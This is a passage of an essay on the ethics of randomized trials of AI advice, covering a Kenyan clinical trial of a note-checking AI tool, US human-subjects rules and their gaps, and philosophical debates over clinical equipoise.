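# The Ethics of Randomized Trials of AI Advice on Real People

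## What a trial of AI advice is and which rules govern it

In a randomized trial of AI advice, researchers let chance decide who gets recommendations from an AI system and who doesn't, then compare what happens to the two groups. The recommendations may go straight to a patient, student or borrower, or to the doctor, teacher or loan officer who deals with that person. Whoever receives them may follow or ignore them, which sets AI advice apart from systems that act by themselves. Researchers call each group an arm. The control arm gets usual care, the service people would have received without the trial.

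One such trial took place in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya run by a company called Penda Health. It covered nearly 10,000 patient visits, according to NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a news report from July 2026. Half of the clinical officers, who see patients on their own much as nurse practitioners do, typed their notes while GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, checked them in the background. A green signal meant no problem, yellow offered guidance on a small problem, and red warned of something critical. The other half took notes on a computer without the tool. Six Kenyan family physicians then graded the notes and judged that the clinicians with the AI had made better diagnoses and treatment plans. It is less clear whether the patients fared better. Treatment failures, such as death or unresolved symptoms, were 23% lower with the AI,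 but there were so few in either group that the difference could be due to chance.

### Why researchers assign people by chance

Judging an AI adviser by whether patients do better than they did the year before it was installed is easy but can be badly misleading. A program in Camden, New Jersey, that didn't involve AI shows why. Nurses, social workers and community health workers visited people with very frequent hospital stays in the months after discharge, and the idea won national attention and spread to other cities. *Health Care Hotspotting* (2020) reports a trial that randomly assigned 800 patients to the program or to usual care. Admissions among the program's patients fell by 38 percentage points from the six months before enrollment to the six months after, but they fell by a similar amount among patients receiving usual care. Within 180 days of leaving hospital, 62.3% of the program's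 patients had been readmitted, compared with 61.7% of the others.

The explanation is probably who enrolled. Every patient was in hospital at the time and had at least one other stay in the preceding six months. Patients therefore joined the program when their health was unusually bad, and many people in that position improve whatever anyone does for them. Amy Finkelstein, the MIT economist who led the trial, told MIT News that anyone who looked only at the program's own patients would think it had "caused a huge reduction in readmissions." People could make the same mistake about an AI adviser. A clinic that buys one after a run of missed diagnoses will probably miss fewer the next year, whether or not the software helps. Comparing clinics that bought the adviser with clinics that did not has a different problem, because the buyers may have more money or keener staff.

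Let Y(1) be the outcome a person would have with the advice and Y(0) the outcome the same person would have without it. The effect of the advice on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe because each person experiences only one of the two outcomes. A before-and-after comparison uses the person's own past in place of the missing Y(0), but the past is a poor substitute whenever anything else is changing. A trial uses the control arm instead. Because a coin toss decides who gets the advice, assignment is unrelated to age, illness, income or any other characteristic, including those nobody thought to measure. The average Y(0) is therefore the same in both arms apart from chance, and the difference between the arms' average outcomes estimates the average effect.

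Randomization removes systematic error from a comparison, but chance still matters, and a trial may be too small to answer the question people care about most. In the Camden trial, the 95% confidence interval ran from a 6-point fall in readmissions to a 7.6-point rise, which rules out a benefit anywhere near 38 points but not a small one. The problem was worse in the Kenyan trial because treatment failures are rare in primary care. Bilal Mateen, who helped write the study and heads AI work at its sponsor, the health nonprofit PATH, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take a trial of about 139,000 people.

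### Who gets the advice, and who knows about it

In Kenya the AI advised a professional about a client. The clinician read the AI's prompt and decided how to respond, and that decision affected the patient. A trial in this first setting always affects at least two people, who may have different interests in it.

An AI system can also advise the public directly, as when a chatbot tells someone whether a rash needs a doctor or how to contest a debt. That person reads the advice, decides whether to trust it and bears the consequences, with no professional to catch an error. A tool that advises professionals could later advise the public too. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician who took no part in the Kenyan study, suggested to NPR that a tool of this kind could eventually interact with patients directly.

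In the third setting, the person affected does not know that an AI system played any part. Radiology is the standard example. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026), a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, describes how AI systems sort the queue of scans, flag suspected abnormalities and shape a radiologist's first impression, all out of the patient's sight. The note proposes requiring providers to tell patients when AI has become a "meaningful participant" in a diagnosis, but would not give patients a right to refuse the AI or to demand a human-only reading. The proposal concerns ordinary care. A trial in this setting could conceal from a patient both that AI influenced the diagnosis and that random assignment determined whether it would.

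### Treatment by lot and the Belmont principles

Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a 4-month-old boy who came in with a fever and a stuffy nose. Njeri thought he had a cold, but a yellow box on the screen flagged the child's fast heart rate. Njeri listened with a stethoscope and heard a whoosh, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," Njeri said. In a trial, a child with the same defect could just as easily be seen by a clinician in the control arm. But Nicholas Okumu, an orthopedic surgeon and AI researcher in Kenya who was not part of the study, worries that new systems could give bad advice that leads to grave errors.

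In either case, chance rather than anyone's judgment of what the child needs determines which kind of care the child gets, partly so that researchers can learn something that will help other people later. Doctors ordinarily have a duty to choose what is best for the patient they are treating. In a trial, that patient takes on some risk, or gives up some possible benefit, for the sake of future patients. One well-known reply to this concern is that random assignment wrongs nobody as long as experts honestly disagree about which arm is better, a condition called clinical equipoise.

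American research ethics took its present shape in response to abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers watched the course of untreated syphilis in poor, rural Black men and withheld effective treatment long after it became generally available. In 1974 the US Congress created a national commission to identify the principles that should govern research on people. The commission published the Belmont Report in April 1979, and the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) keeps the text online as *Read the Belmont Report*. The report rests on three principles.

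Respect for persons requires researchers to treat people as capable of making their own choices and to protect those who are less capable. In practice, this mainly means obtaining informed consent, which the commission divided into information, comprehension and voluntariness. The commission thought that research subjects, who are essentially volunteers, may want to know considerably more about the risks than patients seeking needed care.

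Beneficence requires researchers to avoid harm, and to maximize possible benefits and minimize possible harms. The commission cited the physiologist Claude Bernard, who held that one should not injure one person whatever the benefit to others. But it also observed that avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful, which may expose people to risk. As a compromise, it gave special weight to the risks and benefits to the research subject, but allowed that the interests of others can sometimes justify a risk if researchers protect the subject's rights.

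Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. Testing an AI adviser on patients in poor clinics so that rich hospitals could buy a proven product would clearly violate this principle. The Kenyan trial looks more just because the tool cost 4 cents per patient and addressed the shortage of specialist backup in the clinics that tested it.

The commission also distinguished research from practice. Practice means interventions "designed solely to enhance the well-being of an individual patient or client," with a reasonable expectation of success. Research aims to test a hypothesis and contribute to general knowledge. Novelty alone does not turn practice into research. A hospital that gives an untried AI adviser to every doctor may therefore be engaged in practice, which needs no ethics review. If it gives the adviser to only half of them in order to publish a comparison,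 it is doing research and needs review. The commission wrote that radically new procedures should be formally studied early on, and that medical practice committees should insist on it. In a note to that passage, however, it declined to make any policy on "social experimentation," because the problems there might differ substantially. The Belmont Report therefore does not rule on trials of AI advice about welfare benefits or debts, though its principles plausibly carry over to them.

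### What the Common Rule requires

The principles became binding through the Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects, known as the Common Rule because many federal agencies share it. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) gives the version now in force. It defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge," whatever the organizers call the activity. A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Intervention includes changing a person's surroundings for research purposes. Under these definitions, the subjects of a trial in the first setting can include both the clinicians, whose screens the researchers alter and whose decisions they record, and the patients, whose records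 they read.

An ethics committee, which American law calls an institutional review board, must approve the research before it starts. The committee must have at least five members, including at least one whose concerns are mainly nonscientific and at least one with no tie to the institution. Nobody with a conflicting interest may take part in the review except to supply information. The institution's officials can block a study the committee has approved but cannot approve one it has rejected.

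The committee must determine that the design minimizes risks, that those risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge sought, and that the researchers will choose subjects fairly and seek informed consent. Two limits on how it weighs risks and benefits are relevant to AI. The committee should count only the risks that the research adds, not those of care people would receive anyway. It should also disregard the long-range effects of applying the study's findings. For example, it should not reject a trial out of fear that good results will lead hospitals to cut staff.

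To obtain informed consent under the rule, researchers must tell people that the study is research and explain its purpose, length, procedures, foreseeable risks and benefits, and any alternatives to taking part. Researchers must also say that people can refuse or leave without penalty. A committee may waive consent under certain conditions, one of which is that the study poses no more than minimal risk.

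The rule exempts some federally funded research from most of these requirements, including studies of normal educational practices in ordinary schools, if they are unlikely to hurt students' learning, and federal projects that evaluate public benefit programs. A comparison of teaching methods that includes an AI tutor might qualify for the first exemption, if AI tutoring already counts as a normal practice. A federal agency that tests AI advice for its caseworkers would fairly clearly qualify for the second.

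### Whom the rule leaves out

The Common Rule covers research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates under the rule. When the agencies revised it, they chose not to extend it to clinical trials without federal funding (Federal Register, *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects*, 2017). The rule therefore usually does not require a company that tests its own product with its own money to consult a committee or ask for consent.

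Such tests are very common. An A/B test, in which a company randomly shows each user one of two versions of something, is a randomized trial under another name. *The Upworthy Research Archive* collects 32,487 experiments run by Upworthy, a US media website, and notes that headline writers don't need a committee's approval to run such experiments.

The best-known dispute over the gap concerns Facebook. In 2014 a Facebook employee and two academic co-authors published an experiment that had reduced emotional content in the news feeds of hundreds of thousands of people to see whether the mood of their own posts would change. The paper treated users' agreement to Facebook's data use policy, which they accept when they open an account, as informed consent. Cornell University's ethics committee had decided that the project was outside its remit because Facebook had run the experiment for internal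 purposes. After an outcry, the journal published an expression of concern, which Retraction Watch reproduced. The editor worried that the study might not have been fully consistent with the principles of consent and opting out, but accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule.

Cornell could have chosen to put all its research under federal oversight, whoever funded it. For years, an American institution could do this by checking a box on its Federalwide Assurance, the form on which it promises HHS to follow the rule. Cornell had unchecked the box, according to The Laboratorium's *Three Letters About the Facebook Study* (2014). That option now appears to be gone for all institutions. HHS set out a plan to remove it in July 2025, and in March 2026 its research protection office issued a revised form, which HHS describes as clarifying that the regulations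 apply to research the department conducts or supports. In its case for the change, HHS explained that institutions may still apply the rule to all their research as internal policy, but the federal office will not oversee the additional research.

Other laws fill part of the gap. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own definition of research, which Marshall University's *What Constitutes Research* summarizes as an experiment with a "test article," such as a drug or medical device, on one or more people. This definition can cover a privately funded trial if the AI adviser counts as a medical device, though not all advisory software does. State and foreign laws apply alongside the federal rules. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, reports that AI and the growth of health data have renewed questions about whether the Common Rule's protections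 are adequate, since the rule does not cover research on information that does not readily identify anyone.

### An invented case: a network of 20 clinics

Suppose a private network in the United States runs 20 primary care clinics, each with five clinicians, and handles about 300,000 visits a year. A vendor offers the network an AI adviser that reads the clinician's notes during the visit and suggests diagnoses to consider, tests to order and drugs to avoid. The clinician is free to ignore the suggestions, and the patient never sees them. Some of the network's clinicians expect the adviser to catch serious mistakes. Others expect frequent false alarms that will slow them down and lead them to click through its suggestions without reading them.

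The network's director could turn the offer down or install the adviser in all 20 clinics at once. The director could also use it for a year with only some patients, clinicians or whole clinics, chosen at random, and count how many patients in each group come back within two weeks with the same complaint unresolved or worse.

Under the Common Rule, installing the adviser everywhere is not research, so no ethics committee has to review it. A trial funded by the network itself probably also falls outside the rule because it has no federal support, and the director might add that the trial is only meant to improve the network's own service. If a university team joins with a federal grant and plans to publish, the same trial needs a committee's approval and either the subjects' consent or a waiver. The FDA's requirements could apply with or without the grant, depending on whether the adviser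 counts as a device. A patient at one of the clinics could be assigned the same software by the same lottery whether the trial is privately or federally funded.

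## The view that experts must disagree before people are randomized

In *Medical Experimentation* (1974), the law professor Charles Fried introduced the word "equipoise" into research ethics to resolve the conflict between a doctor's duty to each patient and random assignment. He described the doctor's traditional duty as "one of unqualified fidelity to that patient's health," as quoted by the philosopher Alex John London in *Equipoise* (2020). Fried reasoned that a doctor with this duty may enroll a patient only if the doctor is personally unsure which arm would be better for that patient, a condition called individual equipoise.

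The standard is strict because "unsure" means evenly balanced. The doctor weighs the benefits and harms of each option by their probabilities and compares the totals. Individual equipoise holds only when the doctor's own expected value of Y(1) − Y(0), the effect of the AI advice on this patient, is zero. If the doctor expects either the advice or usual care to be even slightly better, the doctor owes the patient that option.

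### Why one doctor's uncertainty is too fragile

In *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, Benjamin Freedman (1987) agreed that a trial needs equipoise but argued that requiring such an exact balance would prevent almost any trial from starting or finishing.

The problem is that investigators usually have a preference before the first patient enrolls. They test a new treatment because they have some reason to think it might work, and collecting those reasons is usually enough to make them favor one side. Thomas Chalmers, a physician, had suggested randomizing from the first patient so that no early results could sway anyone. Freedman answered that researchers often need earlier, uncontrolled work to settle matters such as the dose, and that the preference tends to form while they are still writing the trial plan.

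If a trial does start, its results soon upset the balance of evidence between the arms. People tend to notice the problem late, when the difference is just short of statistical significance. But the last pair of patients adds no more to the statistical conclusion than the first. An investigator who feels uneasy about randomizing near the end should therefore have felt uneasy after the first pair.

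Many trials try to avoid this by letting only an independent committee see the results before the trial ends. Freedman thought this secrecy made things worse under Fried's standard, because a doctor has a duty to find out whatever bears on a patient's treatment. Agreeing not to look at the results is then like failing to call the laboratory about a patient's test.

These worries were also practical. Freedman cited a breast cancer surgery trial that closed for lack of patients, largely because the surgeons were not in equipoise about the operations.

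London adds that individual equipoise permits some trials that nobody should run. Suppose strong evidence already shows that two drugs are equally good. A doctor who knows this has no preference, so Fried's standard allows a trial. If the evidence is right, the trial can run to its planned end without changing anyone's judgment, but nobody will learn anything from it. The standard forbids a trial where doctors hold strong and opposite views, even though that trial could change how they treat people.

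Several writers had responded by loosening the doctor's duty. The statistician Paul Meier thought that most people would give up a modest expected benefit so that medicine could learn something. Freedman doubted that enough patients would, especially very ill ones, and noted that their doctors might refuse even if the patients agreed. He wanted to keep the duty and change whose uncertainty counted.

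### Freedman's replacement

Freedman instead proposed the standard of clinical equipoise. Under this standard, every expert can have a firm opinion, as long as the opinions conflict and each side recognizes that the other has evidence and consists of responsible, competent people.

He set two conditions for an ethical trial. Clinical equipoise must exist at the start, and the design must make it reasonable to expect that a successful trial will end the equipoise. If the results could not change the minds of the experts who disagree, the trial exposes people to risk for nothing.

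Some doctors prefer one treatment and enroll patients in the trial anyway. Freedman imagined investigators telling an ethics committee that they would want the new treatment for their own families. He did not think this ruled out the trial, though many people would. He argued that medicine is a social practice, since doctors earn a license by mastering knowledge that the profession has tested, and courts judge malpractice by comparing a doctor with other doctors. A preference that rests on a hunch, or on evidence too weak to convince colleagues, therefore has no special moral authority.

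Freedman also observed that luck largely determines whether a patient sees a doctor who prefers one treatment or an equally good doctor who prefers the other. London adds that when experts disagree, the treatment a patient gets outside a trial depends on where the patient lives, which doctors the insurance covers and who happens to be on call. Forbidding the trial doesn't change this, and it loses the chance to find out which experts are right.

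This is probably the best argument for clinical equipoise, and it works well when both options are already widely used. It fits less well when an AI adviser is available only inside a trial, because people outside the trial get usual care and there is no existing lottery for the trial to replace. The control group then loses nothing it would otherwise have had. The people given the AI adviser are the ones who need the protection of expert opinion, because the trial exposes them to something new.

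Freedman thought patients must still give consent even when experts disagree. In his view, doctors should tell patients about the disagreement, and a doctor with a clear preference, based on more than a hunch, may have a duty to disclose it. A patient who trusts that doctor's judgment over the profession's can then decline to take part.

### Trials that the two conditions rule out

Freedman's own example of a forbidden trial was a trial of Laetrile, a discredited cancer remedy whose supporters had lobbied for tests. Because no experts supported it, there was no disagreement among them for a trial to resolve, and political pressure could not change that.

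A dispute in 2026 was about much the same point. The United States planned to fund a trial of hepatitis B vaccine on 14,000 newborns in Guinea-Bissau, half of whom would not get the shot, although the World Health Organization recommends it. The infection has no cure, and infants run the greatest risk of carrying it for life. Guinea-Bissau canceled the trial after international criticism, according to allAfrica's *Guinea-Bissau Cancels Controversial US-Funded Hepatitis B Vaccine Trial on Newborns* (2026). The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Health Journalism Glossary* notes that the objections centered on equipoise. The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has long expressed doubts about vaccines. On Freedman's view, an official's doubts matter only if a responsible part of the expert community shares them.

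Disagreement can also end without researchers noticing. *Is the concept of clinical equipoise still relevant to research?* (Hey, London and colleagues, 2017) cites a review of 64 trials of aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding during surgery. The estimate of the drug's effect had settled after 12 trials. Researchers could have avoided the other 52, which gave thousands of patients inferior care for little scientific gain, by paying attention to clinical equipoise.

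The second condition excludes trials in which investigators narrow the range of patients and control the setting so closely that they learn little about ordinary practice. Suppose the clinic network tested its AI adviser only on simple cases, with the vendor's staff sitting beside each clinician. Doubters who expect false alarms to slow a crowded clinic would learn almost nothing from the results, and by Freedman's reasoning that is an ethical fault as well as a scientific one.

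### An example with numbers

Suppose a clinician in that network is 55% confident that patients do better with the AI adviser, option A, than with usual care, option B, and that of 100 informed experts, 70 favor A and 30 favor B.

Fried would first ask how much the patient could gain or lose. Let g be the patient's gain from A if A is better, and suppose A harms the patient by the same amount if B is better. The expected gain from A is then 0.55g − 0.45g = 0.10g. Because this is positive, the clinician owes every patient the adviser and may not randomize anyone. Randomizing becomes permissible only if the clinician thinks the possible harm is about 22% larger than the possible gain, because 0.45 × 1.22g is roughly 0.55g. If the harm is slightly more or less than that, one option has the better expected outcome and the clinician again may not randomize.

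Freedman would permit the trial. Thirty experts in a hundred prefer usual care, and if they are competent and know the evidence, the clinician's slight preference for A doesn't matter. Even 90% confidence in A wouldn't matter. But the trial would have to be good enough to persuade either the 30 or the 70 that they were wrong.

Now suppose the clinician does think the possible harm is 22% larger, so that both standards allow the trial to begin, and early results favor A. The strength of the results is how many times as likely they are if A is better than if B is better. By Bayes' rule, each person multiplies their odds that A is better by that number. If the strength is 3 to 1, the clinician's odds go from 55:45 to 165:45, which raises the probability that A is better from 55% to 79%. The table adds two experts who initially thought B was probably better.

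| Strength of the results for A | Clinician | Mild doubter | Firm doubter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No results yet | 55% | 20% | 5% |
| 3 to 1 | 79% | 43% | 14% |
| 4 to 1 | 83% | 50% | 17% |
| 20 to 1 | 96% | 83% | 51% |

At 3 to 1, the clinician clearly expects patients to do better with the adviser, so Fried's standard requires the clinician to stop randomizing. But if both doubters weigh gains and harms equally, they still favor usual care, so the community still disagrees and Freedman would let the trial continue. He would stop it once the people who can see the results, usually the monitoring committee, believe that no open-minded clinician who knew the results would still favor usual care.

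When disagreement ends depends a great deal on how firm the doubters are. If all 30 are mild doubters, it ends once the results pass 4 to 1. This is weak evidence, about as strong as two heads in a row are that a coin has heads on both sides. If a respectable number are firm doubters, the results have to pass 19 to 1.

### Whether the standard relieves the doctor

Philosophers have criticized clinical equipoise for decades. Desmond (2024), in *Clinical equipoise*, reports that critics have called it a myth and a "moral balm," but says it is still the de facto gold standard for an ethical trial.

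The philosopher Fred Gifford has been one of the most persistent critics of this view. He argues that choosing a treatment for one patient requires less evidence than approving it for general use. A doctor has to act today and should choose whatever looks better, even if the evidence is weak. Approval affects everyone who will ever have the condition, so it requires much stronger evidence. Experts will therefore start to agree about what to do for the next patient before anyone knows enough to set policy. If the trial stops at that point, it won't produce the knowledge that justified it. If it continues, the investigators can no longer honestly tell new patients that experts disagree. Gifford thinks that relying on disagreement among experts therefore hides the conflict between the interests of current and future patients without resolving it.

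The 4 to 1 row of the table is the kind of case Gifford has in mind. London, Kane and Kimmelman (2023), in *Varieties of Community Uncertainty and Clinical Equipoise*, reply that he underestimates how much real experts differ. Critics of a new treatment may want more evidence than its supporters, or a different kind. A drug can be extremely effective in a trial and still leave both doctors and regulators unsure whether it has a rare, fatal side effect. London and his colleagues see no principled reason for doctors and regulators to need different amounts of evidence, and they note that policymakers can use other kinds of study to settle any remaining doubt.

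The reply is persuasive where some experts have firm doubts or where the important outcomes take years to appear. It is weaker where doubt is mild and widely shared, and a community may not stay divided for as long as a trial needs. It also doesn't answer Gifford's complaint that the doctor, at 79%, is still letting chance give some patients what he or she thinks is the worse option. Freedman would have to answer that the doctor's duty was only ever to provide care that competent colleagues would endorse, which someone who agrees with Fried about the duty will not accept.

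### What counts as disagreement

Scott Gelfand, another philosopher, objected that Freedman's requirement is ambiguous. It could mean that experts actually disagree, or that they would disagree if they all knew the evidence. Freedman's paper supports both readings, since he counted controversy that was merely imminent and wrote of what an open-minded, informed clinician would think. With a new AI adviser, the two readings can easily lead to different conclusions. Most doctors may never have heard of it and so not disagree about it, or they may disagree only because half of them have not read the research.

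Gelfand concluded that the better reading makes too many trials unethical, the same objection Freedman had raised against Fried. Informed disagreement could be scarce, since experts who share all their evidence may well share most of their conclusions. But Gelfand later defended a slightly modified version of the requirement in *A partial defense of clinical equipoise* (2019), so he apparently came to think the problem could be fixed.

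Ethics committees already have a procedure that relies on the hypothetical reading. According to *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?*, a committee examines the study plan and the literature, consults independent experts if necessary, and asks whether practitioners would disagree if the evidence were widely known. The committee does not have to poll practitioners, but its few members must estimate what a whole profession would think.

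The required size of the dissenting group is also unsettled. London and colleagues place each expert on a scale from 0 to 100% confidence in the new treatment, and require "at least a reasonable minority" on each side of 50%. They don't say how large that minority must be, or whether a few experts who strongly favor the treatment can balance many who slightly doubt it. A 70 to 30 split would probably meet the requirement under any reasonable reading.

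In *At what level of collective equipoise does a clinical trial become ethical?* (1991), Johnson and colleagues tried to find a numerical limit on how uneven expert opinion can be. They presented imaginary trials to people from many parts of British society and asked at what split of expert opinion they would vote against each trial if they sat on an ethics committee. Fewer than 3% would accept a trial once opinion was more uneven than 80 to 20, according to *A statistical framework for quantifying clinical equipoise for individual cases*, and the researchers recommended that split as the limit. The survey is decent evidence of what the public will tolerate, but it can't show that a trial at 85 to 15 wrongs anybody. A strict limit would also block some of the trials that London and colleagues consider most useful.

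London and colleagues argue that the way opinion is distributed among experts matters, as well as how evenly they are split. If every expert is near 50/50 between the options because good evidence shows they are equal, a trial is harmless but pointless. If experts have hardened into two camps, even a good trial may not change their minds. In 1970, a large trial found that tolbutamide, a widely used diabetes drug, was ineffective and possibly harmful, but many physicians did not believe it. They therefore think the best time for a trial is early, when a small but serious group has begun to favor the new option and most experts still prefer the old one.

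### The patient in front of the doctor

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in *Evidence, Belief, and Action* (2002) that equipoise focuses on the wrong question. It concerns what experts should believe about two treatments in general, but a patient wants to know what to do, and a belief alone doesn't settle that. Suppose a test suggests a serious disease, but the doctor thinks it is probably a false alarm. If the treatment is cheap, safe and effective, the doctor may sensibly give it anyway. Similarly, experts could be quite unsure which of two treatments works better even when one is plainly the better choice for a particular person.

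In an early reply, a 2003 letter to the editor, Mann, Djulbegovic and Gold separated three decisions: whether the trial is acceptable at all, whether a doctor should offer it to a given patient, and whether that patient should accept. In their view, clinical equipoise applies to the first. But this comes close to conceding Hellman's point, since it leaves the patient's protection to some other principle.

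Emily Evans and Alex John London gave a stronger answer. They agreed that a decision has to take account of the stakes and the patient's condition, but argued that experts can disagree about that decision. A patient's doctor might recommend A, all things considered, while an equally good doctor who examines the same patient recommends B. Both are sure what should be done. If a reasonable minority of experts would side with each of them, then A and B are both acceptable for this patient, and so is a coin toss between them. Evans and London thought it would be unjustified paternalism to keep the patient out of a trial of A against B because one doctor had a preference.

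On this version, a trial may be acceptable in general but not for a particular person. Experts might disagree about the AI adviser for most patients but agree that it misreads the symptoms of newborns. The clinics could run the trial as long as they left newborns out. This seems to meet Hellman's objection, though it takes more work, because somebody has to judge each patient's case, or at least each kind of patient. London notes that the statistician Joseph Kadane designed a trial that did this with computer models of several experts.

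### Two standards for two questions

In *Rehabilitating equipoise* (2003), Paul Miller and Charles Weijer argued that Fried's and Freedman's standards are compatible because they address different questions. Fried's standard concerns when a doctor may offer a patient a trial without betraying the patient's trust, and Freedman's concerns when society, acting through an ethics committee, may approve a trial. Miller and Weijer considered each standard incomplete by itself, so they held that a trial should satisfy both.

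Taken literally, this would bring back every difficulty of Fried's standard. *Determining Research through Underdetermined Treatment* (Schwab 2004) made that criticism and added that patients have no say in whether equipoise exists, though the trial puts their bodies at risk. Miller and Weijer later relaxed the requirement on doctors. Under their "clinical judgment principle," a doctor may offer a trial unless the doctor both believes that doing so would be medically irresponsible and has evidence that ought to convince colleagues. The clinician at 55% could enroll patients under this rule. The clinician at 79% probably could too, as long as the early results were too weak to persuade the doubters.

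London poses a dilemma for them. If the new principle requires less than a doctor's full duty to the patient, it doesn't answer the question that Miller and Weijer say matters most. If it requires as much, it is the same as Fried's standard. He also imagines a profession so divided that each camp considers the other's treatment irresponsible. An ethics committee could approve a trial, but no doctor could enroll anyone, and patients would keep getting one treatment or the other without anyone learning which was better.

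Miller and Weijer could escape the dilemma by saying that a doctor's duty requires only competent care, which is close to what Freedman thought. The doctor's separate check would then mostly serve to identify patients with unusual risks. Evans and London had already found a way to do that by asking what experts would recommend for the individual.

### London's version

London goes further and argues that the doctor's duty was the wrong starting point. Economists, psychologists and public health workers also run randomized trials. If the rules come from medicine, the same study with the same risks faces different standards depending on whether a physician leads it. This is a serious gap for AI advice, because a trial of advice on debts or welfare benefits may not involve a doctor at all. The duty is also too strict. Surgeons remove kidneys from willing donors, which a duty to do nothing that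 impairs a patient's health would forbid.

London replaces it with a principle of equal concern, that research must not undermine a participant's standing as the moral equal of other participants and of the people it is meant to help. On this view, everyone has an equal claim to protection of their basic interests, which are the abilities and freedoms a person needs to form and pursue a plan of life. Baldness, unlike serious illness, usually doesn't threaten these interests, so researchers could ask volunteers to take a placebo for it even though effective treatments exist.

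Clinical equipoise then becomes a test that researchers apply to each participant. An option is admissible for a participant if experts disagree, or are uncertain, about whether any other available option would be better for that person. The trial passes if every arm to which the person could be randomly assigned is admissible. Each participant therefore gets something that at least a minority of reasonable experts would recommend. The relevant experts depend on the subject, so for a trial of AI advice about debt they might be debt counselors and consumer lawyers.

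London tests the account on response-adaptive randomization, in which new participants become more likely to get whichever option has done better so far. Critics object that some people are still assigned to the option that is doing worse. London asks them to imagine sending each patient to an expert chosen at random. If 70% of experts favor A and 30% favor B, the patient has a 70% chance of getting A. That chance rises as results come in and some experts change their minds, but B remains something a competent expert would have recommended until no reasonable expert still favors it. This argument works only if the odds in the trial roughly match expert opinion as it changes, which the trial's designers would have to show.

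The test also depends on which options count as available. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, American hospitals treated patients in advanced intensive care units that were almost nonexistent in the affected West African countries. London doesn't think a trial in those countries had to match that care. Participants can normally claim the same standard of treatment as other people in their country, measured by what its health system could attain and sustain. Researchers aren't excused from providing a treatment just because it is unavailable, since those in power may have neglected the people who need it.

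Trials often include extra scans or blood draws that serve only the research. The test of expert disagreement does not apply to these, because no expert thinks they are good for the participant. London would allow them if researchers keep the total risk within what society already accepts from comparable public service, such as volunteer firefighting. Franklin Miller and Howard Brody, who reject equipoise, think it is arbitrary to let participants bear that kind of risk for science while requiring experts to disagree about everything else.

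## The view that fair treatment and consent matter more than expert disagreement

Miller and Brody's complaint about scans and blood draws is part of a larger argument against equipoise. Miller, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and Brody, a physician and medical ethicist, think defenders of equipoise took a rule from medical treatment, which aims to help the patient, and applied it to research, which aims to produce knowledge. In *A critique of clinical equipoise* (2003), they concluded that the ethics of the two activities differ fundamentally and that researchers should abandon clinical equipoise. In their view, investigators must not exploit participants by using them unfairly for the benefit of others, but do not owe them the best available care.

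Many participants confuse research with treatment. They assume that whoever runs the trial chose their treatment because it suited them, as their own doctor would. Research ethicists call this mistake the therapeutic misconception. People who make it may agree to a trial without realizing what they are giving up. Miller and Brody argue, more provocatively, that experts make the same mistake when they think an investigator must offer what a good doctor would.

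Miller and Brody (2007), in *Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics*, supported this by describing a double-blind trial. The doctor picks a drug by coin toss, and neither doctor nor patient knows which drug it is. If that counts as proper care, they argued, a doctor is "nothing more than a medication-dispensing machine," because ordinary care requires a judgment about the individual patient. This is a good reason not to describe a trial as treatment. But it doesn't show that people lose their claim to competent care when they join a trial, and that claim is most of what Freedman wanted to protect.

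The argument also loses some force when the trial is of AI advice. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians in both arms examined each patient and decided what to do, and chance determined only whether software checked their notes, so a patient who believed the clinician was trying to help was right. *Therapeutic Misunderstandings in Modern Research*, from ASAHP, an association of health professions schools, describes a similar change in cancer research. As trials merge with routine care, the original idea of the therapeutic misconception fits less well, but misunderstandings may matter more.

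### The seven requirements

For the content of non-exploitation, Miller and Brody relied on a list that Emanuel, Wendler and Grady set out in *What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?* (2000). It has seven requirements:

1. Social or scientific value. The study could improve health or add important knowledge, and the researchers will share the results.
2. Scientific validity. The methods can answer the question. A trial with too few people fails, even if somebody might later pool its results with those of other trials.
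3. Fair subject selection. Researchers choose people for scientific reasons. They don't pick the poor for a risky study because they are convenient, or the powerful for a promising one.
4. A favorable risk-benefit ratio. Researchers keep the risks as low as they can, and the benefits to participants and society outweigh the risks that remain. Payment doesn't count as a benefit, since a large enough payment could then justify any risk.
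5. Independent review. People with no stake in the study can approve it, change it or stop it.
6. Informed consent. Participants understand the purpose, risks and alternatives, and agree freely.
7. Respect for potential and enrolled subjects. Researchers protect people's privacy, let them leave, watch over their welfare, and tell them about new risks and about the results.

The second requirement is awkward for a trial like the Kenyan one, which was large enough to compare diagnoses but far too small to compare deaths.

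Miller and Brody accept that research has a utilitarian purpose, since a few people take risks so that many can benefit. They treat the requirements as limits on how researchers may pursue that purpose. A study needs value and validity to justify even a minor inconvenience to participants, but great value doesn't excuse a study that would do them serious harm.

Consent ranks no higher than the other requirements on the list. Emanuel and colleagues thought that researchers could sometimes do without it, as when they test an emergency treatment on unconscious patients, and that consent alone could never make a study ethical. They also included clinical equipoise under scientific validity, reasoning that if experts already agree which treatment is better, there is nothing to test. Miller and Brody kept the seven requirements but rejected clinical equipoise.

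### A placebo when a proven drug exists

Miller and Brody rejected equipoise because they think it combines two principles. The first, which everyone accepts, is that a trial needs an honest null hypothesis, meaning that nobody yet knows the answer to its question. The second is that researchers may never randomize anyone to a treatment they know to be inferior to the standard one. Miller and Brody think the second principle seems obvious only because people confuse it with the first.

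Their example is a trial that compares a new antidepressant with a placebo for six weeks. Nobody knows whether the new drug will beat the placebo, so there is an honest null hypothesis. But several existing drugs have already beaten a placebo, so the people given the placebo get something inferior to those drugs.

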